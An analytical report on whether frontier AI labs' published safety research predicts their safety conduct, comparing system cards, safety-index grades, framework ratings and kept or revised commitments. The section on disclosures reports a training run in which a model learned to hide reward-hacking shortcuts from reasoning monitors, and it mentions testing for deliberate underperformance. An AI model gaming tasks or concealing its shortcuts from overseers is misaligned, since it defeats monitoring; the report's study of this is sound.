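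The contents are fuller than in 2025. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It has separate sections on outside testing and on whether the model might notice it is being tested and deliberately underperform.

### Whether the tests support the claims

A system card can be long and published on time without justifying its conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reviewed reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models lacked dangerous abilities. The main criticism was that the companies gave results without explaining why they showed the model was safe.

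OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three biology tests and did well on a fourth. OpenAI said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with biological threats but could not yet do so, and it did not explain how it could tell. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for stronger safeguards, but mostly did not explain what its thresholds meant or which tests led to that conclusion.

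The review also criticized the labs' elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw out everything a model can do. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts. On another set of research tasks, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, though the evaluation group METR had already got 0.51 from the previous model. Anthropic cautioned that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so a company has little commercial reason to fix it.

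Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were visible, and said that public information did not allow a systematic analysis. A review like this is also biased towards what labs make visible. For example, Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but published no results, which left reviewers little to criticise.

The argument in the cards then changed. About three months later, Stein-Perlman noted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, but argued that their safeguards would stop extremists from using those abilities. For that to be true, filters must block harmful answers and security must be good enough to prevent theft of the model weights. A card can report tests of the filters, but its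 conclusion now also depends on security that outsiders mostly can't inspect.

To judge safeguards, a reader needs test results from before and after the company adds them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by the research group FAR.AI, found OpenAI's report on its o1 model the most transparent about this, but found concerning gaps in reporting across the industry. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM and recommended more openness where reporting was still limited.

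### Disclosures that do a company no favours

Some publications are harder to explain as advertising. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake Google made in training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts, meaning getting credit for a task without doing it properly, and in one training run it accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well.

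The penalty partly taught the model not to mention its shortcuts. The shortcuts it openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like success on a dashboard, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The disclosure reveals an error at Google and a way in which a model can become harder to monitor, which competitors can now watch for. Like Anthropic's blackmail experiments, it is better evidence of commitment than a flattering result would be, but it probably did the company little harm. Google used the episode to illustrate its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, which makes the company look fairly good, and outsiders can't know what other mistakes it chose not to describe.

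### What stays unpublished

Delaney and colleagues list national security among the reasons to withhold safety research, along with lack of time and the fear of helping attackers or rivals. The national security concern is that foreign governments can read the papers too. They say the pressure to withhold varies by topic. Interpretability work is relatively safe to publish, while some work on resisting attacks could show attackers what they need to overcome.

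Paper counts favour labs that specialise in interpretability. If two labs do equal amounts of safety research, but one studies how models work internally and the other builds defences against misuse, the first will probably publish more.

Labs also differ in their internal rules on publishing. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers at DeepMind seem to find it harder than those elsewhere to get resources or permission to publish. This is weak evidence because it rests on personal acquaintance, but if it is right, DeepMind's 40 papers understate its safety research by more than Anthropic's 46 do. DeepMind's count would then partly reflect what its managers allow outsiders to see, making it a worse measure of what the lab knows about safety.

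### When the law requires disclosure

Until August 2025, labs published system cards mostly under voluntary commitments. Since then, laws in Europe and the United States have started to require much of what the cards contain.

California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and details whose publication would endanger security. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

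The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company can sign it to show that it meets binding duties under the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, a company sends the EU's AI Office a report on each of its riskiest models before putting the model on the market. It has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Future of Life Institute also lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that are in force or forthcoming.

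These duties weaken a published card as evidence of goodwill, for the same reason that heavy publishing says little if every lab does it. Suppose that without a law 90% of responsible labs and 50% of others would publish a card on time. A punctual card would then raise the estimated chance that a lab is responsible from 50% to 64%. If a law raises those rates to 99% and 95%, a punctual card raises the estimate only to 51%. A missing card remains just as damaging. In both cases it lowers the estimate to 17%, because a lab that isn't responsible is five times as likely to fail to publish. (All the rates are invented.)

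The same laws may make cards more reliable, since a company can now be penalized for misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Evidence of goodwill has to come from what a company publishes beyond its legal duties. Google's account of its training accident probably qualifies, since neither text clearly required the company to publish it. Cards from before August 2025 are also better evidence of a company's own choices than current ones are, as are the late and missing cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.

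## Company ratings compared with research counts

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, the source of the paper counts, also grades the companies' safety practices. The counts and grades are therefore easy to compare but not independent.

### How the index works

The Future of Life Institute sorts its evidence on each company under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). Its staff gathered the evidence from public documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a 35-question survey. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sent it to seven reviewers, mostly academics.

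Reviewers give each company a letter grade for each domain rather than for each indicator. The indicators have no fixed weights, so one reviewer might judge governance mainly by a company's legal structure and another by its treatment of whistleblowers. Not every reviewer grades every domain. The Institute converts the letters to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A−, and so on down to 0 for an F), averages them within each domain, and averages the six domains to get an overall score.

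| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

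The index seems to round scores down to get the overall letter grades. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, although one passage in the index calls it a C+. Rounding also makes some small gaps look large. Alibaba Cloud passes and xAI fails, though their scores differ by only 0.22 points.

The governance grade suits the test better than the overall grade, because the overall grade includes a domain that counts safety papers. The four governance indicators are a company's legal structure, how public its whistleblowing policy is, how good that policy is, and its record with employees who raise concerns. Only the last measures conduct. Reviewers choose their own weights, so a good governance grade could be based mostly on documents.

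The other kinds of conduct are harder to extract from the index. Lobbying and incident reporting fall under information sharing, where they are mixed with matters such as whether a company publishes its chatbot's standing instructions. The index leaves out security spending.

### The rank correlation, step by step

The Institute publishes no correlation between its paper counts and its grades, so the calculation below is this report's own. A rank correlation replaces each count or grade with the company's place in the order. Four companies have no counted papers, so they tie for sixth to ninth place and each gets the average of those places, 7.5. The same four have an F for governance, so each gets 7.5 there too.

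| Company | Papers | Rank by papers | Governance grade | Rank by grade | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | B | 1 | 16 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 2 | C− | 3 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 28 | 3 | C | 2 | 6 |
| Meta | 9 | 4 | D+ | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | 5 | D− | 5 | 0 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 7.5 | F | 7.5 | 6.25 each |

The average rank is 5. The last column subtracts 5 from each of a company's two ranks and multiplies the results. Google DeepMind, for example, gets (2 − 5) × (3 − 5) = 6. The products add up to 54.

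The next step is to divide by the total that a perfect match would give. Squaring each company's distance from the average rank gives 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + (4 × 6.25) = 55 for the papers, and the grades give 55 as well. (If the two totals differed, the divisor would be the square root of their product.) So

rank correlation = 54 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.98.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for a match this close. These nine grades, four of them identical, can be assigned to nine companies in 15,120 distinct ways. Only five of those, about 1 in 3,000, give a correlation of 0.98 or more.

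But most of the correlation comes from the difference between labs that publish a lot and labs that publish little or nothing. If Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had governance grades in the reverse order of their paper counts, the correlation across all nine companies would still be 0.93.

Among the leading publishers, the evidence is much thinner. Without ties there is a shorter formula:

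rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n³ − n),

where n is the number of companies. Among the top four, the only disagreement is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind change places. Each has a rank difference of 1, so the squares add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Leaving out Meta gives 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

Four companies can be ranked in 24 orders. One matches the ranking by paper count exactly and three others differ only by swapping two neighbours, so a correlation of at least 0.8 would arise by chance in 4 cases out of 24. For three companies, a correlation of at least 0.5 would arise by chance in 3 cases out of 6.

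Small changes would also greatly alter the result for the top three. If Google DeepMind's governance grade were one step higher, it would match OpenAI's and the correlation would rise from 0.5 to 0.87. If the counts left out 2025, Google DeepMind would have the most papers and the correlation would be −0.5. Paper counts are therefore almost no help in comparing governance at these three labs.

A rank correlation also doesn't measure how good any of the companies are. Anthropic comes first in both columns, but its overall grade is a C+. Even in existential safety, the domain that includes the paper count, it received a D+ with 46 papers.

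### Why 0.98 overstates the link

The same calculation shows almost no link a year earlier. In the Summer 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies on governance. Anthropic got an A−, OpenAI and xAI a C−, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) a D+, Google DeepMind a D and Meta a D−. The rank correlation between those grades and the number of papers from 2023 and 2024 is 0.02. Including papers from 2025 raises it only to 0.21. Google DeepMind had published the most papers by the end of 2024, but all three companies with no papers got better grades than it did.

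By 2026 Google DeepMind and Meta had risen, while xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai had dropped to an F. Some of these changes may reflect new facts. xAI had presented itself as a benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public good. It gave up that status in May 2024, but this became public only in August 2025. The falls at DeepSeek and Z.ai are harder to connect to conduct, since the 2026 index records no whistleblowing incident at either. The reviewers may have become stricter about missing evidence. The correlation moved from 0.02 to 0.98 in a year, which makes it a poor basis for prediction.

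The two summer editions also allow a rough check on whether a lab's rating improves when it publishes more. Anthropic published nearly twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2024, but its overall score barely moved, from 2.64 to 2.66. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all published fewer papers, and their scores rose by 0.18, 0.25 and 0.26. Across these four companies, the rank correlation between the change in papers and the change in score is −0.8. A correlation of +0.8 would be just as likely to arise by chance, and the Institute added indicators between the two editions. The result is therefore no reason to think that publishing makes a lab worse, but it also doesn't support the idea that a lab's conduct improves as its output grows.

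The overall score has a correlation of 0.90 with paper counts, partly because the score itself gives credit for research. The Future of Life Institute reports that the three leading labs had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the rest in existential safety only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The direct effect on the overall score is small, since a D+ is worth 1.3 points and adds about 0.2 to an average over six domains, while Anthropic leads Mistral by 2.33. Other kinds of safety research output affect the score more. System cards supply much of the evidence for risk assessment, and another domain is entirely about published frameworks.

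Governance grades avoid this direct counting but could still show a halo effect, in which a rater's general opinion of a company influences their marks on separate questions. The Institute gave every reviewer all the evidence, including the paper counts, and the same reviewer may grade several domains. Someone impressed by Anthropic's research might judge its legal structure more generously. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places in every domain, which we would expect either from a halo effect or if the three really were better all round.

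Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether reviewers who admired a lab's research also graded its governance generously. A better test would have one group of reviewers grade governance without seeing evidence about research.

There is some evidence that any halo effect was limited. Meta scored higher than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in four domains but lower in current harms, where it got a D− and they each got a C−. One reviewer cited Meta's record on children's safety, including a jury finding of $375 million. Reviewers were apparently willing to depart from their general view of a company when they had specific evidence. The number of papers also correlates less strongly with grades for current harms (0.83) than with grades for governance.

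Missing information is probably a bigger problem than the halo effect. The Institute's grading scale describes an F for governance as "governance absent or nominal", and a company that discloses nothing looks to a reviewer like one with no governance. Labs that publish papers may also be more willing to publish policies and answer questionnaires. Openness would then raise both their paper counts and their grades, even if they behaved no better than other labs.

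The survey is consistent with this. The five companies that answered it all ranked higher overall than the four that didn't. If answering had nothing to do with rank, this would happen once in 126 times. Good companies may be more willing to answer. But xAI answered the previous survey, didn't answer this one and fell from fourth place to seventh. Not answering can't be the only reason it fell, because the reviewers also cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

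Differences in law and company size could also produce a correlation, even if the labs were equally committed to safety. The four leading publishers are all American, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers. The Institute notes that Chinese companies' lack of voluntary commitments may partly reflect how regulation works in China, so it gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules. xAI is also American but received an F, so being American isn't enough for a good rating. A lab with a large budget can afford both an interpretability team and a compliance department, but a rich parent company doesn't guarantee either, since Alibaba is enormous and published only four papers.

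### The interests of the graders

The Future of Life Institute isn't a neutral auditor. It says in a two-page summary of the index that it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes several prominent people who share that concern.

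A worried panel will probably give every company lower grades, which affects the grades themselves more than the ranking. A grudge against one company would affect the ranking more. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, an advocacy group that has been in dispute with OpenAI and that OpenAI has subpoenaed. The Future of Life Institute says it chose its reviewers partly for their lack of conflicts of interest, and there is no public evidence that Revanur graded OpenAI unfairly.

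Even an unfair reviewer would have had a limited effect on the ranking. Suppose only three reviewers graded each domain and one of them always marked OpenAI a full grade too low. Correcting this would raise OpenAI's score by 0.33 to 2.61, which would still be second to Anthropic's 2.66.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, which customers can fine-tune and equip with whatever safety controls they need. Four of the bottom five companies release model weights openly, so the objection could apply to others besides Mistral. It has some merit for current harms, where the Institute tests the model as released and checks whether fine-tuning can remove its safeguards. It doesn't explain Mistral's F for governance, because a company that releases its weights can also publish a whistleblowing policy.

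### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates companies more narrowly and in more detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

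One criterion, for example, asks whether a framework states the maximum risk the company will accept, such as a number of deaths from a biological attack. A framework scores 0% if it doesn't mention this, 25% if it partly addresses it, 50% if it addresses it moderately well, and up to 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers made the first round of scores and two others reviewed them. Unlike the Institute's panel, the researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can see where they disagree with it.

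Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%. Most companies, for example, scored zero on whether they had an executive in charge of risk.

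Five of the twelve companies are also in the Institute's index:

| Company | Safety papers | Institute's overall score | SaferAI overall | SaferAI governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 | 34% | 49% |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 2.01 | 20% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 28 | 2.28 | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 9 | 1.32 | 21% | 15% |
| xAI | 0 | 0.65 | 16% | 16% |

Across these five companies, paper counts have a rank correlation of 0.9 with the Institute's governance grades but only 0.3 with SaferAI's governance scores. With five companies, a correlation of at least 0.3 arises by chance about a third of the time. Google DeepMind accounts for most of the gap, because it has the second-most papers but SaferAI's lowest governance score of the five, below xAI, which has no papers. SaferAI looks at who makes and checks decisions under a framework, while the Institute looks at legal structure and whistleblowing.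 Because the correlation depends so heavily on how governance is defined, an outsider can't infer much about governance in general from paper counts.

SaferAI also scored Meta a point higher overall than Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework made more explicit commitments to model threats and monitor systems after release, while Google DeepMind's used more discretionary wording. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), Google DeepMind replied that SaferAI had left out some of the lab's safety efforts.

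SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also covered research papers and system cards. It deliberately dropped them, partly because companies differ so much in how much they publish, which could favour the larger ones. The narrower method rewards promises whether or not a company keeps them, so a lab that makes detailed promises and ignores them will score better than a careful lab that writes little down. The method also doesn't assess whether a promised threshold is set at a sensible level.

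SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, which it discloses. It helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, and G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The criteria come from earlier work led by SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the ratings. A company that SaferAI had advised would be likely to score well even without favouritism.

### Whether the raters agree

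The Institute and SaferAI rank the five companies they both cover in the same order, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. But SaferAI scored frameworks from 2025, including a version of Anthropic's that the company has since replaced. The correlation with the Institute's Summer 2025 scores, which are closer in time, is 0.7, because the Institute then ranked xAI ahead of Meta in its index.

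Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, like the Institute, rates Google DeepMind above Meta. Stelling and colleagues report its scores as 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta, while their own are 20% and 21%. AI Lab Watch and the Institute both consider a wider range of practices, including safety research, than Stelling and colleagues do.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman describes the scorecard as mostly a collection of information but defends its percentages as "much better than nothing". One reader called the scores guesswork and asked what 37% was supposed to mean, which is a fair question about any of these ratings. The difference between 20% and 5% is probably meaningful, but the one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings is probably too small to matter.

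Agreement between raters is strong evidence only if they could have made different mistakes, and these three share material. The Future of Life Institute uses AI Lab Watch's list of papers, SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks, and evidence that SaferAI supplied, although the Institute's own reviewers do the grading. If SaferAI misread a framework, the error could therefore reach the Institute's reviewers. If AI Lab Watch's list missed a lab's work with outside researchers, the lab could lose credit in two ratings.

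All three raters also focus mainly on catastrophic risk and rely on what companies disclose, so they would all tend to overrate an open company and underrate a secretive one. Their agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of xAI is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent investigations would be. Their disagreement over Google DeepMind is more useful. Google DeepMind scores well ahead of Meta in the ratings that include a lab's research, but level with it in the one based only on written commitments.

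An earlier scoring of company policies by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence found a similar split within Meta, which scored 48% overall. Meta scored well for prioritising research on AI risks and lost points mainly on securing model weights and preventing misuse. Much of the loss follows from Meta's policy at the time of releasing its weights openly, which the policy's defenders consider good for safety. But the scores show that a company can do well on research and badly on security under the same rater.

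### What lies behind the "unreliable proxy" finding

The Future of Life Institute's conclusion that stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for practice may not settle whether safety research predicts safety conduct. It rests on reviewers' comments about three companies, which compared what each company's leaders say in public with what the company does in business and politics.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has said that the world must take AI risks as seriously as climate change. But the reviewers considered Google "largely uncooperative on policy", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a summit in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. For OpenAI, the reviewers pointed to its shifting positions on state safety bills and its connection to a political group that campaigns on AI. Elon Musk told a jury in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", and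 the reviewers contrasted such warnings from him with xAI's silence on most policy questions.

These examples are reasonable, but the Institute didn't list each company's statements and count how many its conduct contradicted. It also doesn't say how many of the seven reviewers shared the view. In some of the examples, the statement and the conduct came from different people. Hassabis, for instance, doesn't run Google's lobbying.

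The finding is also weak evidence about research. The three companies it names have 40, 28 and 0 papers, so the gap appears at companies with many papers as well as at one with none. Anthropic, which has the most papers, isn't among the three, and the reviewers credited it with generally positive engagement on policy. But the index describes a gap there too. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%. While his public warnings became sharper, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind.

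## Whether published commitments were kept

SaferAI gives a detailed promise a good score whether or not the company keeps it, so checking whether companies keep their promises requires a record of what they did afterwards. Such records exist for companies' 2023 commitments to the White House, OpenAI's pledge of computing power and the leading labs' pause commitments, but all have large gaps.

### The White House commitments

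Fifteen companies signed the White House voluntary commitments in 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights and report publicly on what their models can and can't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies on each, using what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

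Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Companies earned about 53% of the points on average, so two people assigning points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect. A major reason for the disagreement was that the commitments were vague. For example, they include "protecting children" without explaining what would count.

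OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Apple came last with 13.3%. Some points were easy to get. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which its models don't produce. Without those items, it would have scored 20 out of 26 (77%), about the same as Google. The top six were the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and membership alone earned two points.

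One indicator covers whether a company advances AI safety research, and three others cover how it protects model weights. Readers can compare the two using the study's appendix, though the study itself doesn't.

| | Some credit for weight security | No credit for weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Credited with safety research | 5: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | 7: Apple, Cohere, IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Scale AI |
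| Not credited with safety research | 0 | 4: Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Stability AI |

All five companies with credit for security also had credit for research, but seven others had credit for research and none for security. If five companies had been given security credit at random, all five would have been among the twelve with research credit about 18% of the time, so the table is weak evidence of a link. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on security, but each met only two of the three indicators.

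The table counts Palantir as a zero. The researchers scored Palantir in two ways, so the study gives two averages for weight security. One of its tables gives Palantir full marks by default because it isn't a frontier developer, which produces the 22.9% average in the text. Elsewhere, the researchers list Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, which produces the 17% average in the abstract. The lower figure is better because Palantir showed no evidence of protecting anything.

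The research indicator is also crude. A company gets one point whether it publishes one paper or fifty. OpenAI earned its point with its safety framework, and Cohere earned its point partly by giving grants to outside researchers.

Another indicator measures whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, which means identifying the team and giving it adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection got this point, and Inflection got no credit for safety research. So 11 of the 12 companies credited with safety research published no adequate evidence that they had empowered such a team.

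Paper counts allow a finer comparison, but only four of the companies on the Future of Life Institute's list signed the White House commitments. By the end of 2024, Google DeepMind had 24 counted papers, Anthropic 18, OpenAI 14 and Meta 5. Without the two indicators on safety research and adversarial-test results, OpenAI scores 23 out of 28 on the commitments, Anthropic and Google 22 each, and Meta 19. The rank correlation between these scores and paper counts is 0.32, but it would be −0.87 without Meta. Leaving out the six other indicators about public reporting doesn't change the order of the scores. With so few companies, the White House scores offer no real support for inferring a company's conduct from its research.

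A bigger limitation is that the study measures what companies disclose. A zero for security means a company published nothing specific enough to earn a point, and a company might reasonably keep details of how it protects its models private. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

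The researchers didn't use news reports or leaks. This probably helped OpenAI, because journalists reported in May 2024 that it had failed to keep a promise about safety research.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to study how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to this. Kahn's sources, about six people familiar with the team's work, said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips.

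All of these people spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. By then Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader and an OpenAI co-founder, had also left, and OpenAI had disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

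Whether OpenAI broke the promise depends partly on what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said the company never explained how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It then owed the effort 20 units by July 2027. At an even pace, the team would have received about four units by the time OpenAI disbanded it. If most of the computing power was to come in the final year, the team might have received only one or two. A total far below 20% after ten months therefore does not prove that OpenAI broke a four-year promise. The rejected requests are better evidence, because a company that intended to keep the promise had little reason to refuse a team so far below its allotment.

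OpenAI later told US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not only this team. That reading is hard to reconcile with an announcement about a new team, but it lets OpenAI count other safety work towards the total. The company could still maintain that it is keeping the promise, and outsiders have no way to check whether it is.

OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had in 2023, so the promise also became a smaller share of the company's total as that total grew. If the total grew tenfold by 2027, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. A reader who remembered only the 20% figure would greatly overestimate the commitment.

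This case matters for the inference because the promise was about safety research. If publishing research predicts anything about a lab's conduct, it should predict whether the lab funds the research it has promised. Yet OpenAI's counted safety papers rose from 2 in 2023 to 12 in 2024, the year it disbanded the Superalignment team. A count of papers also can't show research that was never done. The team did publish some work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

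### Anthropic's promise to pause

Keeping a commitment to pause could require a lab to give up far more than a fifth of its 2023 computing power. Anthropic made such a commitment in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required higher levels for more dangerous models. Under the 2025 version, for example, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon needed ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft.

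Anthropic described the promise more strongly in some documents than in others. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. But when Anthropic announced the policy, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

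Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how the exceptions grew in the meantime. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, also let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people believe the promise was more binding than it was.

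Anthropic also revised smaller promises before or as they came due. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but in February 2026 it described its higher levels as still largely undefined. By then it had replaced the original deadline with a later one, which required it to describe the safeguards before training or deploying a model that needed them. In May 2025 it also amended the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may not have broken the rules in force at the time in either case, but someone who had relied on the 2023 text would feel let down.

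Anthropic (2026) admits to some clear lapses on its page of policy updates. In 2024 it completed one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The company considered the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The lapses were minor, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But here too, Anthropic found a rule hard to follow and then relaxed it.

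### Version 3 of the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry recommendations include some safeguards that Anthropic had previously promised to adopt itself. The company writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

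Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It will then delay until its own measures are at least as good.

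A model counts as highly capable only if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Neither promise applies to a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in such a race, and the company gives that situation as its reason for the change.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post accompanying the new policy. The company said it had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, particularly for biological weapons. It also said that governments had acted slowly, that American politics had turned towards competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards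 in the old policy alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

These are serious reasons, but Anthropic knew about some of them when it made the promise. According to the same post, the company already expected in 2023 that it would find the highest safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and it hoped governments would help by the time the safeguards were needed. Anthropic was therefore partly relying on government action to keep the promise, although the wording put the obligation on Anthropic.

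The timing also invites suspicion. The old policy required Anthropic to make a formal case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. In Anthropic's defence, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as the announcement, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That report covers similar ground to the formal case, so the company wasn't simply avoiding the work.

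In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would instead release models based on arguments it found reasonable. In a follow-up post, he added that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. This second objection is harder for Anthropic to answer, because an employee who joined because of the pause commitment can't take back the years spent at the company, even if its reasons for changing course are good.

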